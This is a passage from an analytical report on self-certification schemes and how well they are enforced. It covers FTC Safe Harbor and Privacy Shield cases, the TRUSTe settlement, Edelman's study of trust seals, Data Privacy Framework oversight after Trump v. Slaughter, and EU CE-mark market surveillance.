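| 2011–2012 | 3 (Google, Facebook, Myspace) | Breach of the principles |
| January 2014 | 12 | Lapsed certification |
| February and May 2014 | 2 | False claim of participation |
| April 2015 | 2 | Lapsed certification |
| August 2015 | 13 | 7 lapsed, 6 never applied |
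| Total | 39 | 36 false claims, 3 breaches of the principles |

The total of 39 cases matches Ramirez's count and the FTC's *Privacy & Data Security Update* for 2015. *Claiming Privacy Shield Participation on Your Website*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, gives the same split by period, with ten cases up to 2013, fourteen in 2014 and fifteen in 2015.

### Whether the cases deterred anyone

By the autumn of 2013 the FTC had brought ten actions, and Connolly had just counted 427 false claims. Three of the actions concerned the Safe Harbor principles, and the other seven, equal to 1.6% of Connolly's count, concerned false claims. The share of false claims that led to a case was even lower, because all seven cases dated from 2009 and other companies must have made false claims over the next four years and removed them before Connolly's count. Between 2009 and the autumn of 2013, a company with an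 outdated claim on its website therefore had less than a one in fifty chance of facing a case. If a case cost it $50,000 in legal fees and lost business, the expected cost of leaving the claim up was about $800.

Some companies may have been deterred even though the risk of being caught was low, because some executives overestimate such risks or dread any letter from a regulator. The behavior of lapsed companies is more direct evidence. Connolly's counts suggest that they were about as likely to leave a false claim standing in 2013 as in 2008. If the 2009 cases had frightened many companies into removing false claims from their websites, that likelihood should have fallen.

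Connolly blamed the choice of cases. The FTC had brought six when it could have brought hundreds, and it had picked small companies while household names were making the same false claims. None of the six belonged to a seal program, and none suffered any real sanction. This explanation is plausible, but some companies probably also forgot to renew their certification. The case against ExpatEdge Partners won't deter an office manager who doesn't know that the certification has lapsed.

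The FTC then brought cases more quickly, with 29 over false claims in 2014 and 2015. If the number of false claims stayed near 427, the chance of facing a case rose to roughly 7% over those two years. That may have changed some companies' behavior, but the effect is unknown because Connolly's last count dates from September 2013 and the scheme ended two years later.

The risk of an FTC charge for a substantive violation was tiny throughout. Retail Consumer Products Law (2015), a law firm's blog, reported over 4,300 certified companies in August 2015. In fifteen years, the FTC charged three companies with breaking the principles they had certified to.

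### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

Safe Harbor companies could pay an outsider to check their declarations. One of the best-known sellers of such checks was TRUSTe, which began as a non-profit and became a for-profit company in 2008. It licensed seals to websites that met its privacy requirements, with separate programs for Safe Harbor and for COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy. A news report, *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), compared the seal's standing with that of the Underwriters Laboratories mark on electrical goods.

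Seal programs had not prevented false Safe Harbor claims. Connolly testified in 2013 that more than a quarter of the companies making false claims were linked to a seal program. Some of these programs published member lists that showed companies as Safe Harbor participants when the Commerce Department's register did not.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. TRUSTe had stated on its website that it rechecked every seal holder each year, but the FTC alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that after 2008 TRUSTe had let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit in their privacy policies, using wording TRUSTe had originally supplied.

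TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites in January 2006, according to *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009). If that number stayed the same for seven years, about 10,900 annual rechecks fell due, and the 1,000 that TRUSTe missed were roughly one in eleven. Most seal holders probably got their yearly review, but visitors could not tell from the seal whether a particular site had.

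TRUSTe paid $200,000, which *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* describes as surrendered profit, so it was not a fine. The payment comes to less than $200 for each recheck TRUSTe missed, while a seal cost up to $7,999 a year. The order bars TRUSTe from misrepresenting how or when it certifies companies and from giving others wording that does so. It also requires TRUSTe to keep detailed records of its COPPA work for ten years. The order covers TRUSTe's Safe Harbor certifications too, although the FTC did not allege any Safe Harbor violation and the case is not among the 39 Safe Harbor cases.

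The FTC used the same legal theory against TRUSTe as against Directors Desk: the company had published a false claim about its own conduct. The FTC did not allege that the sites TRUSTe had failed to recheck were mistreating anyone's data.

### Edelman's test of the seal

Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School examined whether sites with a seal were any safer than sites without one. He took about half a million of the most popular websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, and looked up which held a seal from TRUSTe or its competitor BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureau.

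Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. It also looked for excessive pop-ups, scams and links to other bad sites.

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
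|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. One site on TRUSTe's list, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts. After Edelman gave it an email address, that address received 485 messages a week.

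TRUSTe's sites might have done worse because companies that buy seals tend to run complicated sites, with forms and downloads, that have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups. TRUSTe's sites still did worse, by a smaller but statistically significant margin. His regression estimates imply that roughly 7% of the sealed sites in this group were untrustworthy, compared with 5% of the others.

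The BBBOnLine result is much weaker. Three sites were bad when about seven would be expected, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. Among the complicated sites, the estimate points the other way, but it isn't significant either. The data don't show that sites with BBBOnLine's seal were safer.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, arguing that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It stated that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also responded about four sites that Edelman had singled out, saying that two had left the program, one had never held a seal and was on the member list because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification program.

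The complaint about the measure is partly fair. TRUSTe's rules required a site to disclose what it did with personal data and to offer choices about it, and a site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking them. Edelman knew this and replied that ordinary users take a seal as a general sign of good practice, which seems right. But the study then tested whether the seal meant what people thought it meant, so it is only indirect evidence about whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules, and the later FTC case is better evidence on that question.

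There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The main result rests on fifty sites, although chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that size. Nearly 95% of TRUSTe's sites passed. And the study covered TRUSTe's general privacy seal, so it can't show how Safe Harbor-certified companies treated European data.

In a comment under the company's reply, Carolyn Hodge, writing for TRUSTe, said that some companies had left the program because Edelman had pointed them out. This tends to support his complaint that outsiders were the ones who exposed bad members. He had found that TRUSTe's published reports listed 3,416 user complaints since January 2003, and that TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything.

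### Adverse selection and who pays the certifier

Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection. This occurs when one side of a deal knows something about itself that the other side can't see, and the terms attract the worst candidates. For example, if an insurer charges everyone the same price, people who expect to make claims are the most eager to buy.

A seal can work in the same way. A famous bookshop gains few customers from one because people already trust it, but an unknown site giving away screensavers may gain many. If both pay the same fee and the certifier barely checks either, the screensaver site has more reason to apply. A strict check would reverse this, since the bad site would have to reform or waste the fee.

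For a seal to be good news about a site, one condition must hold:

share of trustworthy sites that have the seal > share of untrustworthy sites that have it

In Edelman's data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy ones (0.38%). Untrustworthy sites were therefore more than twice as likely to have the seal. A visitor who knew these figures and noticed the seal should have raised her estimate of the probability that the site was untrustworthy from 2.5% to 5.4%.

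If everybody reasoned like that, nobody would pay for a seal. Edelman suggests that the business survived because users learn slowly. TRUSTe's early members were reputable companies, and dubious sites that joined later could benefit from the reputation those members had built. His historical figures fit this account. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. However, he had to judge the earlier members by how their sites behaved at the time of his study, so a site that became untrustworthy in 2004 would also count as untrustworthy in 2000.

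Adverse selection explains why untrustworthy sites apply for a seal, and the certifier's income helps explain why it accepts them. TRUSTe's customers were the companies it judged. Edelman points out in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that a certifier that charges for each certificate earns nothing by rejecting an applicant. Tougher rules would also discourage renewals. The people who rely on the seal pay nothing and have little recourse when it is wrong, because TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

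A certifier's need to protect its reputation ought to make it stricter in the long run, but this incentive seems to have been too weak at TRUSTe, at least in the years Edelman studied. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, so the companies that paid its fee and displayed its logo were to a large extent certifying themselves.

A seal program can charge applicants and still check them carefully. BBBOnLine charged up to $7,000 a year, almost as much as TRUSTe, but required more of its applicants. They had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and meet about three dozen rules on their privacy policies and practices.

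Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad site, and having them or a regulator publish the complaints they receive. Either change would give a certifier a reason to reject bad sites. Without one, a strict certifier has to compete with a lenient one for the same customers. BBBOnLine's privacy program built up a backlog of applications and issued only 631 certificates. By the time Edelman's paper appeared, the program had closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to take part.

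## Privacy Shield and the Data Privacy Framework, 2016 to 2026

Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016 and ran until 2020, and the Data Privacy Framework followed in 2023. Companies still certified themselves under both, but the US Department of Commerce checked more than it had under Safe Harbor, and European and American officials met to review the results.

### Why the court struck down two schemes

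Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy activist, complained to Ireland's data protection commissioner that American law did not protect the data Facebook sent from Ireland to the United States. The commissioner rejected the complaint because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbor adequate. An Irish court then asked the European Court of Justice whether that finding bound the commissioner. In *Schrems* (2015), the European court ruled that national authorities must be free to examine such complaints, and it declared the Commission's decision on Safe Harbor invalid.

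The judges' main concern was government surveillance. The Safe Harbor principles bound companies but not American public authorities, and a company had to disregard the principles wherever they conflicted with national security requirements. The European Commission had not found that American law limited the authorities' access to personal data or gave Europeans a legal remedy against it. The FTC couldn't help, because its powers covered only commercial disputes. The Commission had therefore never established that the United States in fact ensured protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, and the judges saw no need to examine the content of the principles.

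One paragraph of the judgment deals with self-certification. The European Court of Justice wrote that a country may use it, but that its reliability depends essentially on "effective detection and supervision mechanisms" through which the authorities can identify and punish violations in practice. The court did not apply this test to Safe Harbor's record.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield on July 16, 2020, in a second case involving Schrems and Facebook. According to EDPB (2024), a report by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, the court found that American surveillance laws restricted Europeans' rights disproportionately. It also found that Privacy Shield lacked guarantees equivalent to the EU's right to an effective remedy in court. The judges did not decide in either case whether companies had kept their promises, so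 the two rulings are little evidence of whether they did.

### What Privacy Shield added

Under Safe Harbor, a company received the legal benefits from the day it notified the Department of Commerce. Under Privacy Shield, the Department first compared each application with the company's privacy policy and checked that the policy linked to the right complaint form. At first, some companies advertised their membership before the Department had finished its review, so from February 2018 it asked new applicants to submit a draft policy and publish it only after approval, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2018) on the scheme's second year.

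This review made many applicants correct their paperwork but rarely kept anyone out. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2019) reports that the Department rejected nine applications in the year before the third annual review. Five came from companies outside the United States and four from non-profits outside the jurisdiction of the FTC and the Department of Transportation, the two agencies that could enforce the rules, so none was rejected for how it handled data.

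The Department also emailed companies a month, two weeks and a day before their renewal date so they wouldn't forget to renew. Some reminders never arrived because the only contact person had left the company, so the Department asked for several contacts and, from August 2019, wrote to all of them. It moved companies that failed to renew to a separate "inactive" list.

Every quarter, the US Department of Commerce searched for companies that falsely claimed to participate. It checked those that had started but not finished a first certification or a renewal, and those that had not applied to renew. In Privacy Shield's second year, it also examined 100 randomly chosen companies, looked for broken links to privacy policies and assigned a staff member to follow press reports, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra.

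In April 2019 the Department began spot checks on 30 randomly chosen members a month. Staff checked four things:

- whether the company's contact for complaints and requests responded
- whether the privacy policy was freely available
- whether the policy still met the certification requirements
- whether the company's chosen complaints body was available to handle complaints

A company that seemed not to comply received a questionnaire and had 30 days to answer. If its answer was late or unsatisfactory, it got a warning letter and another 30 days. After that, the Commerce Department was supposed to remove it from the list and refer it to the FTC.

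### What the third-year review found

By September 2019 Privacy Shield had just over 5,000 members. The Commerce Department's spot checks had found potential problems in about 28% of cases, most often a contact person who did not respond or a privacy policy that was unavailable online. Most of these companies fixed the problem after receiving a questionnaire from the Department. The Department sent only three warning letters and referred no company to the FTC as a result of a spot check.

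Because the Department chose these companies at random, the 28% is more informative than a failure rate from a targeted inspection. It suggests that around 1,400 of the 5,000 members had a potential problem of this kind. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error of about seven points either way if the Department had made about 150 checks by the end of August. Some of the problems may also have been no worse than an unanswered email. Still, all of these companies had passed a review when they joined, and more than a quarter later seemed to fail an easy test.

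The tests were also narrow. In its *Third annual review of the functioning of the EU-U.S. Privacy Shield* (2019), the European Commission complained that they tended to cover only formal requirements. It wanted the Department to check onward transfers too, by asking companies for a summary or copy of the privacy terms in their contracts with business partners. The rules already allowed this, and it would have taken little more than a letter and an hour or two of reading. A contract doesn't prove that the partner handles the data properly, but a missing contract would have been a substantive violation. The Department did only 360 of even the formal checks a year, so an average member could expect one about every 14 years.

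The register was still unreliable about lapsed certifications. A company could apply to renew up to 30 days late and then had 45 days to finish. If it didn't, the Department sent a warning that gave it another 30 days:

30 + 45 + 30 = 105 days

A company could therefore stay on the active list for about three and a half months after its renewal date, or longer if the Department was slow to notice. In August 2019 the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse searched the list and found about 300 companies still listed after their renewal dates, around 30 of which had been due to renew in 2018. The Department found that 110 had since finished renewing and 73 were still in the process, and it removed the other 119.

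The 300 overdue companies made up about 6% of the active list, an improvement on Connolly's 2008 audit of Safe Harbor, in which about 11% of the companies that the Department showed as current were overdue. But the Hesse authority found the 300 companies using only the dates printed on the list, and the Department could have run the same search at any time. The European Commission recognized that the Department wanted to keep companies in the scheme, where the rules remained enforceable against them, but thought a total of 30 days would be enough.

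The search for false claims worked better. Between October 2018 and the third review, the Department found 669 and sent a warning letter about each. Most of the companies then completed their certification, and some withdrew. The Department referred to the FTC 143 companies that did neither in time, and the referral alone resolved most of those cases. The 669 can't be compared directly with Connolly's 427 false claims in 2013, because it is the total from a year of searches and includes many companies that were merely late.

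These letters reduced the incentive to make a false claim more than the FTC's cases did. Under Safe Harbor, a lapsed member could advertise its old certification for years with little risk of being contacted. Under Privacy Shield, it could expect a letter within a few months, which left little time to profit from the claim and alerted companies that had simply forgotten to renew.

But none of this covered companies that had never applied. The Department had tried general internet searches and found them of limited use. In September 2019 it was relying on tips while it looked for a technical solution, such as software that crawls the web. The Commission considered false claims by these companies potentially the most harmful, because the companies had not put any of the scheme's protections in place.

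### The FTC's cases

The FTC announced its first Privacy Shield settlements on September 8, 2017. The law firm Hunton reports that the three companies, Decusoft, Tru Communication and Md7, had claimed to be certified but never completed the process. The fourth case, in July 2018, was against ReadyTech. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, ReadyTech had begun an application in October 2016 and not finished it. Under Safe Harbor, most defendants had been members whose certifications lapsed. Because the Commerce Department now reviewed applications before listing anyone, a company could start an application, fail to complete it, and still advertise itself as a member.

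The FTC concluded seven more cases between the second and third reviews, all for false claims of participation. Five of the companies (LotaData, DCR Workforce, Thru, Trueface.ai and SecurTest) had not completed their certification. The other two, EmpiriStat and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook data, had let theirs lapse.

The FTC added more substantive charges against those two. Neither had affirmed to the Department that it would keep protecting the data it had received as a member, and EmpiriStat had also skipped the yearly verification of its privacy practices. PubKGroup's *FTC Settles Enforcement Actions Relating to Privacy Shield Certifications* notes that EmpiriStat had left its claim online despite warnings from the Department. The FTC could establish these breaches largely from missing paperwork, without finding out what the companies had done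 with anyone's data.

The European Commission had expected more. In 2018 the FTC had started sending civil investigative demands on its own initiative to look for substantive violations. A year later, the FTC said some investigations were taking longer because it was examining the full range of possible violations. It would not share even anonymous totals, which the Commission found unjustifiable. Confidentiality can protect a company that turns out to have done nothing wrong, but a count of demands sent and investigations closed would hardly have identified anyone. Without those totals, the Commission couldn't tell whether the FTC had investigated thoroughly and found little or had barely investigated.

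One company, the data-center operator RagingWire (later renamed as part of NTT), contested a complaint that the FTC filed in November 2019. The FTC alleged that RagingWire's certification had lapsed and that the company had broken several of the scheme's rules, including the one on verification. The parties settled in 2020, so the FTC got no litigated finding to use against other companies.

The clearest substantive cases came after the court struck down Privacy Shield. In January 2021 the FTC charged Flo Health, the maker of a period-tracking app, with passing users' health information to Facebook, Google and other companies after promising to keep it private. The charges included breaches of Privacy Shield's principles on notice, choice and onward transfer. In January 2025 the FTC charged the web-hosting company GoDaddy with poor security and with falsely claiming to follow the Privacy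 Shield principles, which require reasonable protection of data. In both cases, the Privacy Shield charges were part of a wider case about how the company treated its customers' data, as the Safe Harbor charges against Google, Facebook and Myspace had been.

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, the largest penalty of the period, to settle charges that included breaking the FTC order from its earlier privacy case. That case was one of the three in which the FTC had alleged a breach of the Safe Harbor principles. The new order also forbids Facebook to misrepresent its participation in Privacy Shield or its compliance with that program's principles.

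### The Data Privacy Framework's first year

The European Commission approved the Data Privacy Framework on July 10, 2023, after the United States added surveillance safeguards and created a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints about surveillance. The rules for companies changed little. The Department again reviews draft privacy policies, and it now checks with the applicant's chosen complaints body that the applicant has registered. A company can receive European data under the framework only from the day it appears on the list.

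Officials from both sides met in Washington in July 2024. The European Commission's *First periodic review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (2024) gives these figures:

| | First year of the framework |
|---|---|
| Certified companies | more than 2,800 |
| Applications rejected | 33 |
| Breaches of the principles detected by the Department | 0 |
| Companies referred by the Department to an enforcement agency | 0 |
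| FTC decisions enforcing the framework | 0 |

The zeros could mean that the members were behaving well. The Department had recently reviewed all of them, and trade associations told the Commission that companies had trained staff, reviewed contracts and run internal checks. But the Department had relied mainly on ad hoc web searches and scans of news and social media. It had concentrated on setting up the certification process and was still developing software for more systematic checks.

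Suppose only 10% of the new members had an unresponsive contact or a missing privacy policy, about a third of the rate found in the 2019 spot checks. A single month's batch of 30 random checks would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. If the Department had made a few hundred such checks and found nothing, that would have been good evidence that members were meeting the formal requirements. A few unsystematic web searches could easily miss a company whose contact never answers, and they would almost never reveal how a company uses data internally. The lack of detected violations is therefore mostly a sign of weak checking, and is little evidence for or against compliance.

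Complaints did not fill the gap. The EDPB reports that the independent complaints bodies received only nine eligible complaints in the first year. The FTC received a few that mentioned the framework, including two about companies on the inactive list and two about companies that weren't participating. Those four are very few, but they suggest that some companies were still falsely claiming to participate.

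The EDPB listed the lack of proactive oversight as a concern, as it had under Privacy Shield. The board thought the planned software could supplement investigations of individual companies but not replace them. It also noted that the inactive list had grown longer than the active one. More than 1,100 companies had withdrawn and 2,600 had let their certification lapse. Many of these had presumably joined under Privacy Shield, because few companies could have joined the new scheme and missed a renewal within its first year. The website did not show whether departed companies had returned, deleted or kept the European data they held, and it was unclear whether the lapsed companies had answered the Department's questions about this.

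The FTC told the reviewers that it looked for violations of the framework in every privacy investigation and was investigating several certified companies. As of November 2026, it appears to have brought no cases under the framework since then. It is unclear whether the Department's automated checks are now running or have found anything.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the challenges in court

The framework had more than 3,700 participants in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). By then, a new doubt had arisen about the agency that enforces it.

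In March 2025 President Trump removed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On June 29, 2026 the Supreme Court overturned a 1935 precedent and ruled 6–3 in Trump v. Slaughter that this restriction was unconstitutional (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The president can now dismiss commissioners at will.

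EU law treats independent supervision as a key element in deciding whether another country protects personal data adequately. The Commission's 2023 decision approving the framework expressly relied on the FTC's independence and on the removal rule that the Supreme Court has now struck down. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, pointed this out in a letter to the Commission a month after the ruling and asked it to "closely assess" whether the ruling affects the framework (Talus, 2026, *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*). Schrems's campaign group, noyb (2026), goes further and argues that no other US body could take over the FTC's role, because the alternatives either lack its broad powers or are subject to the same ruling.

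American officials replied that little had changed in practice. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the Department of Commerce, told a privacy conference in November that the FTC could still enforce companies' public commitments and was obliged to do so. Duball reports that Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely shared this confidence, though she described the Commission's assessment as ongoing. Sean Sullivan of BBB National Programs, which sells complaint handling and verification to members, argued in *Why the EDPB's Letter May Ultimately Strengthen, Not Weaken* (2026) that a fresh assessment might even put the framework on firmer legal ground.

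Greenstein is probably right about routine cases. A president is unlikely to care whether the FTC pursues a small software firm over a lapsed certification. The risk is greater with a large company that has friends in the White House, since commissioners now know they could lose their jobs for investigating it. Cases against such companies also involve the most data. But the FTC brought very few substantive cases while its commissioners were still protected from removal, so independence alone did not produce strong enforcement.

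Greenstein also explained why so few complaints reach the FTC. The company itself, an independent complaints body and an arbitration panel can each try to resolve them first, so a case would have to involve "some fairly serious malfeasance" to get that far. This process is a sensible way to settle a customer's request to delete an old account, but it is poor at finding violations that customers can't see.

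The EU's courts may decide the framework's future. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the 2023 decision and lost in September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice the following month, and the case was still pending in November 2026. *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) lists four grounds, which concern the independence and legal basis of the Data Protection Review Court and American intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data. None of the grounds concerns how companies behave or how the FTC supervises them.

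The law firm Skadden expects the Commission to keep its decision in place despite concerns about the FTC, but thinks the court could strike it down (*Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026). Schrems was preparing a new challenge based on Trump v. Slaughter but had not filed it by mid-November. If he does, the judges may have to consider whether the FTC, which enforces companies' promises, is independent enough, a question they did not need to answer when they struck down the two earlier schemes.

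## Consumer products: CE marking, ENERGY STAR and children's goods

The privacy schemes had a few thousand members, while European product rules cover over a million manufacturers, many of which certify their own goods. Product safety also offers better evidence, because an inspector can buy a toaster and test whether the manufacturer's declaration is true, whereas the privacy audits mostly checked paperwork.

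### How the CE mark works

EU law requires goods such as toys, machinery and electrical equipment to carry the letters "CE" before sale. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017), written for a reform of product inspections, explains that manufacturers use the mark to show inspectors that a product complies with the laws that apply to it.

For many products the manufacturer does everything itself. It works out which rules apply, assesses the product, and keeps the designs, risk analysis and test results in a technical file that inspectors can ask to see. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the mark. (The EU's AI Act uses the same kind of self-assessment for many high-risk AI systems.)

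Riskier products, such as gas boilers, lifts and firefighters' breathing masks, also need assessment by an outside body. These "notified bodies" are mostly private firms that a national government has approved, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays it. Some other products need outside assessment only in certain cases. For example, a toy maker can assess its own toys if official European standards cover all their hazards, but otherwise a notified body must examine a sample.

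The technical standards are often much more precise than the privacy principles. Two laboratories measuring how hard a child must pull to remove a teddy bear's eye should get the same result. But most CE-marked products have no yearly renewal and no public register where a shopper could check whether a mark is genuine. Many shoppers may not know what the mark means either. The Product Compliance Institute's *Public consultation on updating the New Legislative Framework and EU product rules* (2025) reports that consumer groups worry about people mistaking it for a sign of quality, and that the Commission has asked whether the mark should appear only in digital form.

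Most checks happen after a product goes on sale, through market surveillance. Each EU country appoints authorities to do this, such as consumer safety agencies and chemicals regulators. They can demand a company's documents, enter its premises, take samples for laboratory tests, and order it to withdraw or recall a product. Customs officers check imports and can refuse them entry.

The European Commission's *The Goods Package* (2017) counted over 500 market surveillance authorities, from one in some countries to more than 200 in others, and described them as short of staff, money and laboratory capacity. The company responsible for a bad product was usually in a different country from the authority that found it, and investigations too often stopped at the border. An earlier Commission evaluation had called market surveillance the weakest part of the system.

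### What European inspectors found

The best-known violation rates come from *Safe products in the EU Single Market* (2017), a European Commission press release for the same reform. It reported that 32% of toys, 58% of electronics and 47% of construction products inspected did not meet EU requirements on safety or consumer information. The impact assessment confirms these numbers and attributes them to national authorities' reports for 2010 to 2013.

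| Products | Share of inspections that found a breach |
|---|---|
| Toys | 32% |
| Low-voltage electrical equipment | 34% |
| Personal protective equipment | 40% |
| Construction products | 47% |
| Electromagnetic and radio equipment | 58% |

The press release's label "electronics" is misleading. The 58% covers rules on radio equipment and electrical interference, and interference can be a nuisance without endangering anyone. The rate for low-voltage equipment, where the rules deal with shocks and burns, was 34%.

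All these samples were targeted, and the impact assessment acknowledges that the figures might therefore overstate the average. The press release left this out.

Two comparisons in the impact assessment suggest how large the overstatement could be. Studies had put non-compliance among gas appliances at 5–10%, but inspectors found it in 41–50% of cases, at least four times as often. For products under the energy-efficiency design rules, an earlier study estimated 10–20%, and inspectors found 23–28% in a category that also included energy labels. These ratios are rough because the studies and inspections used different methods and years, and they differ too much to provide a standard factor for converting the toy figure into a true rate.

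The figures also don't show whether outside approval works better than self-declaration. Lifts, cableways and pressure equipment, most of which need outside approval, were among the sectors with the fewest violations (17% or less). Gas appliances, fireworks and civil explosives need it too, but gas appliances did worse than toys, and inspectors found violations in fireworks and civil explosives more than half the time. Differences in how inspectors chose their targets could explain much of this. Lifts also have expert buyers who would notice missing documents, while fireworks generally don't.

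### Whether good paperwork means a good product

The authorities also ran joint campaigns in which they recorded formal faults, such as a missing mark or declaration, separately from technical ones. They chose the product types, so these samples were targeted too.

| Campaign | Products checked | Fully compliant | Formal faults | Technical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop power supplies, 2012–13 | 136 | 23% | 69% | 44% |
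| Solar panel inverters, 2014 | 55 | 9% | 62% | 67% |
| Mobile phone repeaters, 2014–15 | 47 | 6% | 90% | 68% |
| Drones, 2015 | 79 | 8% | 82% | 51% |

These results bear on a question that the privacy audits couldn't answer, which is whether a company that gets the paperwork wrong also breaks the rules that matter. The European Commission thought that formal faults "may signal the likelihood of technical non-compliance". The table allows a rough test, assuming that all its percentages are shares of the products checked. In the drone campaign, 92% of products had some fault, so the share with both kinds was:

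82% + 51% − 92% = 41%

By the same calculation, about 56% of products with formal faults across the four campaigns also had technical faults, compared with about 45% of products whose paperwork was in order. The Commission expected a difference in this direction, but it is small enough that chance may explain part of it. An inspector who checked only documents would have passed many products with technical faults.

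A CE mark is similarly weak evidence that a particular toy is safe. *EU urges stricter checks for safer goods* (2017), a statement by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organizations, mentions that BEUC's Slovenian member found dangerous toys carrying the mark. In a joint campaign on toys for children under three, 46% of 265 samples failed the physical and mechanical rules, which cover hazards such as small parts that come loose. Only 1.5% of 200 samples released too much of certain chemical elements.

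Many violations are minor. Between 2008 and 2016, national authorities entered 38,946 investigations with a stated risk level in a shared database. They rated the risk as serious in 6%, high in 16% and low in 32%, and found no violation in 24%. The database doesn't represent all inspections, but it suggests that the headline rates include both dangerous defects, such as exploding batteries, and minor faults, such as missing addresses.

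### Parcels from outside the EU

The newest checks concern goods that foreign sellers mail directly to European customers. From April to June 2025, customs officers and market surveillance authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronic items. More than half broke EU product rules, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). A second operation, from October to December, covered 11,338 cosmetics, food supplements and pieces of protective equipment such as bicycle helmets (EU Reporter, *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser*, 2026). A third check looked only at the information in online listings (The Brussels Times, *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short*, 2026).

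| Check | Sample | How officials targeted it | Share that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 20,000 toys and small electronics | Four largest marketplaces | More than half |
| October–December 2025 | Over 2,000 pieces of protective equipment | Four largest marketplaces | 60% |
| October–December 2025 | Nearly 6,000 cosmetics | Four largest marketplaces | 65% |
| 2026 | Nearly 1,700 listings on 35 marketplaces | Childcare and gym products | 42% |

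None of these samples was random, but the targeting in the 2025 operations was unusually broad. Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages* names the four marketplaces in the first operation as Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, which account for more than 90% of the small parcels entering the EU. A high failure rate there can't come from a few obscure websites. Officers may still have picked the most suspicious parcels, in which case the true rates are lower.

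The toys, electronics and protective equipment carry the CE mark, while the cosmetics and food supplements fall under separate rules. Many of the faults were missing labels or documents, but some products contained banned ingredients.

In the first operation, 84% of the products sent to a laboratory were dangerous. Officers sent only a selection of the 20,000, and if they chose the worst-looking toys, the figure is weak evidence about the rest. Toy Industries of Europe's *New EU Safety Gate report* gives a similar figure from the trade group's own test purchases, in which 86% of toys from non-EU sellers on online platforms were dangerous. The group's members compete with those sellers, so it had a reason to look for bad toys.

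Customs checks haven't kept up with the growth in parcels. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, summarizing a Commission report of July 2026, says that officers checked 203 of every million imported items in 2022 and only 65 in 2025, as imports rose from 1.5 billion to nearly 6 billion items. They refused entry to 9.7 items per million. At these average rates, a foreign seller who mails 10,000 items a year can expect to lose one parcel every ten years:

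10,000 × 9.7 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.1 refusals a year

Losing a €15 toy once a decade won't change anyone's behavior. The averages also hide wide differences between countries (Pandiello, 2026, *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows*), so a careful cheat could ship through the laxer ones.

A self-declaration works only if the authorities can reach the company that made it. A German retailer has a shop, a bank account and a reputation to lose, but a seller abroad can disappear and return under another name. The EU has therefore been trying to make sure it can hold someone responsible. Its safety rules for consumer goods already require a "responsible person" in the EU, and the 2026 check of online listings looked for that person's details.

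The marketplaces seem easier to influence than their sellers. In 2026, 91% of those checked had registered with the EU's product safety portal and named a contact for the authorities, up from 53% a year earlier, and all had a contact point for consumers, up from 64%. But 42% of the listings lacked some required detail, and the authorities sent the marketplaces 560 orders about those listings. The improvement was in a few forms that each marketplace fills in once, so it doesn't show that the goods became safer.

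The EU's planned customs reform would make platforms and sellers the official importers, responsible for ensuring that goods comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a planned "European product act" that combines reviews of the rules behind the CE mark, technical standards and market surveillance. In September 2026 the Commission was drafting a law that would make online marketplaces liable, fund surveillance with a fee and centralize some enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026).

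### The covert test of ENERGY STAR

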